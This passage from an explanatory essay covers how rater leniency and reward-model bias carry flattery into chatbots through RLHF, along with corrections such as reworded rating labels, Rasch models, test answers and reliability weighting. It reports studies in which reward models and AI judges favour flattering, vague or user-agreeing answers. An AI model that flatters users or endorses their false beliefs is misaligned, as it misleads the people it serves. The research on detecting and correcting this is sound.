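The distortion $d$ cancels only if it is the same for both answers. Suppose a wrong but flattering answer deserves 2 points and a correct but blunt one deserves 3. If flattery adds 1.5 points in the rater's judgment, the wrong answer will win about 62% of the time.

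Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such preferences in a large collection of comparisons that developers use to train reward models. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time. Some of these choices may be sound, since a list can be easier to read.

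The reward models had much stronger preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like, while trying to keep everything else the same. The reward models preferred the more list-like version 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. But they favoured the more flattering answers about as often as people did, so the bias isn't only in the models.

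Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as the worse response. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. Most of the disagreement remained, however, and the remedy works only on features that the developer has thought to test.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a preference for agreement passes from comparison data to a chatbot. When a user states a false belief, some possible answers agree with the user and others correct them. If the agreeing answers have a higher average reward, mild training will make agreement more common. Under stronger training, the highest rewards matter more than the average, so a few corrections with extremely high rewards can make agreement less common instead.

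The gap in average reward depends on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. What counts is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, which can differ from how often it wins. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten, and a 1% chance in the tenth because the falsehood is outrageous. The average log-odds are

$$0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09$$

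The agreeing answers win more often than they lose, but the reward model will still slightly favour answers that correct the user. A few strong preferences against flattery can therefore outweigh many weak ones for it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

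The reward models therefore scored correcting the user's mistake above agreeing with it on most prompts, but they did the reverse on a large minority. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from human raters. A reward model that can't identify the right answer could also give a confident falsehood a high score.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If so, asking chatbot users to compare two answers to their own questions would leave more sycophancy than asking independent raters, but nobody has tested this directly.

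### Labels that leave room at the top

A developer can keep ratings but change what the options mean. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2018) report a 90-day experiment on the freelancing site whose reputation inflation was discussed earlier. The site added an optional private question to its feedback form and randomly assigned clients to different versions of the question. Every version had six options. Where the options were in words, two were negative, one was neutral and three were positive, so that clients could be kind and still distinguish good work from outstanding work.

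| Options | Average, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Numbers from 0 to 5 | 4.59 |
| "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| The same, with a note that the answer won't affect the freelancer's score | 3.78 |
| The same, without the note and in random order | 3.46 |
| "Much worse than I expected" to "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

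Clients gave freelancers the top rating 80.6% of the time on the numeric scale, but at most 35.8% of the time on the scales with worded options. The first two versions in the table asked the same question, so the labels must have made the difference. Garg and Johari suggest that clients are comfortable giving a 5 for mediocre work because that is what a 5 has come to mean, but would feel dishonest calling the same freelancer the best they had ever hired.

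The ratings in words were also more informative. Clients who called someone the best freelancer they had hired rehired that person at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a 5.

However, the labels mostly spread out the favourable ratings rather than removing the skew. More than 80% of freelancers were still rated "Above Average" or better. Those ratings could be accurate if a few terrible hires had dragged down each client's average, but clients were probably also somewhat lenient. Selection also remains a source of skew, because clients had chosen the freelancers they rated.

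The experiment suggests that privacy does little by itself. The question with numbers was private too, and four-fifths of the answers were still a 5. Telling clients that their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score made no detectable difference either. Perhaps few of them were softening their answers to this question, or they didn't notice or believe the note. Privacy should also ease fear of retaliation more than guilt.

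The new labels may also become less effective with use. Average ratings didn't rise during the 90 days, but Garg and Johari estimate that, among clients who rated at least ten jobs, ratings could rise by a full point after a client has given 100 of them. A chatbot's most active users could reach that number quickly.

Rating labels such as "one of the best answers I've had" would leave fewer ratings bunched at the top of the scale, making it easier for a reward model to distinguish between good answers. But a flattered user could still choose that label for a wrong answer.

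### Centring each rater's scores

The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average score from their scores. If two raters judge the same answers and one always scores them one point higher, this removes the difference exactly.

Subtracting each rater's average score fails when raters see answers of different quality. Suppose one rater accurately scores two answers 4 and 5, and another accurately scores two different answers 1 and 2. After the subtraction, both pairs become −0.5 and +0.5, so the answer that deserved 2 ranks above the one that deserved 4.

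Even with random assignment, centring each rater's scores works only if each rater judges many answers. Suppose quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1, and leniency varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each rater judges four answers, the average quality of those answers also varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5. Centring would then remove the error from leniency but add an equally large error from differences in answer quality. Wang and Shah quote the programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried adjusting reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

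Centring subtracts each rater's average from their ratings, so every rater's new average is zero. This makes the positive skew seem to disappear even if the raters were honest and most of the answers were good, so its disappearance isn't evidence that the correction worked. At best, centring corrects for differences in leniency between raters. It can't recover missing ratings, restore distinctions lost at the top of the scale, or detect leniency towards particular kinds of answer.

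### Estimating how strict each rater is

A better method estimates the quality of the answers and the strictness of the raters together. The many-facet Rasch model, which researchers developed for exams and other human assessments, does this with the equation

$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that a rater chooses option $k$ rather than the one below it. On the right, $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity (the opposite of leniency), and $\tau_k$ is the cut-point between the two options. If $\theta - \tau_k$ is 1, a rater with severity 0 is 2.7 times as likely to choose the higher option as the lower one, while a rater with severity 1 is equally likely to choose either. When the form has several questions, a further term covers the difficulty of each.

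To separate differences between raters from differences between the answers they saw, the raters need to score some of the same answers. Suppose one rater averages 4 stars and another averages 3. If the first also scored their shared answers one star higher, the difference probably comes from the raters. If they gave the shared answers equal scores, it probably comes from the other answers they saw.

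Even with plenty of overlap, the model can't detect leniency that everyone shares. Adding 1 to the quality of every answer and 1 to the severity of every rater leaves the equation unchanged. The model can show that Anna is more generous than Ben, but not that both are too generous. To find out whether they are, a developer has to set the quality of some answers using information other than these ratings.

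Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used such anchors to compare nine language models with people as judges of hateful comments. They took 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, and held those comments' scores fixed while estimating each model's severity. This put people and models on a single scale. But the reference scores came from human ratings, so any leniency the people shared would be part of the scale.

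The cut-points can also reveal a badly designed form. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to the language models' ratings, the cut-points for questions about violence, genocide and dehumanising language came out in the wrong order, so the options weren't working as steps on a scale. Raters can agree well even when a scale doesn't work, as they did on the question about violence (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement).

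*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applied the same kind of model to human and AI ratings of text summaries. But *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that most versions treat a rater's severity as constant, both across the things rated and over the course of the work. That assumption fails if a rater is strict with blunt answers and forgiving with flattering ones, or gets more generous as the day goes on.

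### Test answers and missing ratings

As the example of the thousand thumbs showed, answers of known quality can reveal leniency that all raters share. Suppose people rate everything they see. If a share $u$ of known good answers and a share $f$ of known bad ones get a thumbs-up, and the overall share of thumbs-up is $p$, then the true share of good answers is

$$g = \frac{p - f}{u - f}$$

For the forgiving raters in that example, $p$ is 0.8, $u$ is 1 and $f$ is 0.5, so $g$ is 60%.

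The test answers have to resemble the real ones. In the earlier example of flattery, users approved of 90% of wrong answers that flattered them and 20% of blunt wrong answers. If half of the wrong test answers are flattering and half are blunt, the developer will measure $f$ as 55%. A chatbot that always flatters and is right half the time gets a thumbs-up on 95% of its answers, so the formula will give an accuracy of 89%. Calculating accuracy separately for flattering answers, with $f$ at 90%, gives the correct 50%.

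Test answers, whose true labels the developer already knows, can reveal when raters soften their verdicts or the form makes approval too easy, but only for the kinds of answer the developer includes. The developer can use them to correct the total number of thumbs-up, but not to identify which ones were undeserved. To fix a reward model, the developer has to add the test answers to the training data with their true labels, or get better judgements of the doubtful kinds of answer.

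Weighting can correct for missing ratings, as described earlier, even if the developer knows only how often different groups of users respond. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are about coding and half are in casual chat. Among coding users, 50% are satisfied and 2% of the whole group leave a rating. Among chat users, 90% are satisfied and 6% of the whole group leave one. Then 80% of the collected ratings will be positive. Giving each coding rating three times the weight of a chat rating lowers the figure to the true 70%.

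Weighting ratings by user group corrects only for who responds, and it works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group are equally likely to respond. If disappointed coders usually stay silent, the weighted figure is still too high, and the developer has to find out what the silent users think, for example by paying a random sample of them to answer.

### Correcting comparisons

Comparisons keep the distortions that depend on content, so several groups have proposed ways to correct for them. The most direct is to drop unreliable raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Careless answering clearly affects the results,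 but a filter for consistency would keep a rater who consistently rewards flattery.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest checking whether stress or distressing material changes what raters prefer. They suspect that strained raters favour answers that give immediate emotional validation. If 20% of judgements come from such raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by 3 percentage points. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions won't remove that shift.

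Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to find preferences that drift during a work session, vary with the share of distressing prompts, or change for many raters at once. This might uncover a distortion that ordinary agreement checks miss, since raters who work under the same conditions may all shift together. The distortion is still only a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain affects comparisons of chatbot answers.

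Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and change how much the reward model learns from each comparison. They add a reliability factor $\kappa$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

If $\kappa$ is 1 and the rewards differ by 2, the rater should choose the better answer 88% of the time. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, the rater should choose it only 55% of the time, so the choice reveals little about the rewards and has little influence on training. Developers normally use one value of $\kappa$ for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues asked an AI judge how likely it was that a bias had affected each choice, and lowered $\kappa$ for the choices where bias seemed likely.

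They tested this on questions designed to provoke reasoning errors, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A small language model chose the right answer 42% of the time before training. Ordinary training on the biased labels reduced this to 2%, while training with the adjusted $\kappa$ raised it to 68%.

The improvement is large, but it depends on how often the judge recognises the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four kinds it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most one point higher. The labels were artificial, and every question had a known best answer.

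Flattery may be harder for an AI judge to catch. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three AI systems to choose between answers, they chose the flattering one about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A system told to look for flattery might still detect it, but Horter and colleagues didn't test that.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the comparisons. They subtract a penalty from the reward for any answer that agrees with a user's false belief, leaving the rest of the reward unchanged, and derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. But someone has to determine during training which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them, and Shapira and colleagues haven't yet trained a chatbot this way.
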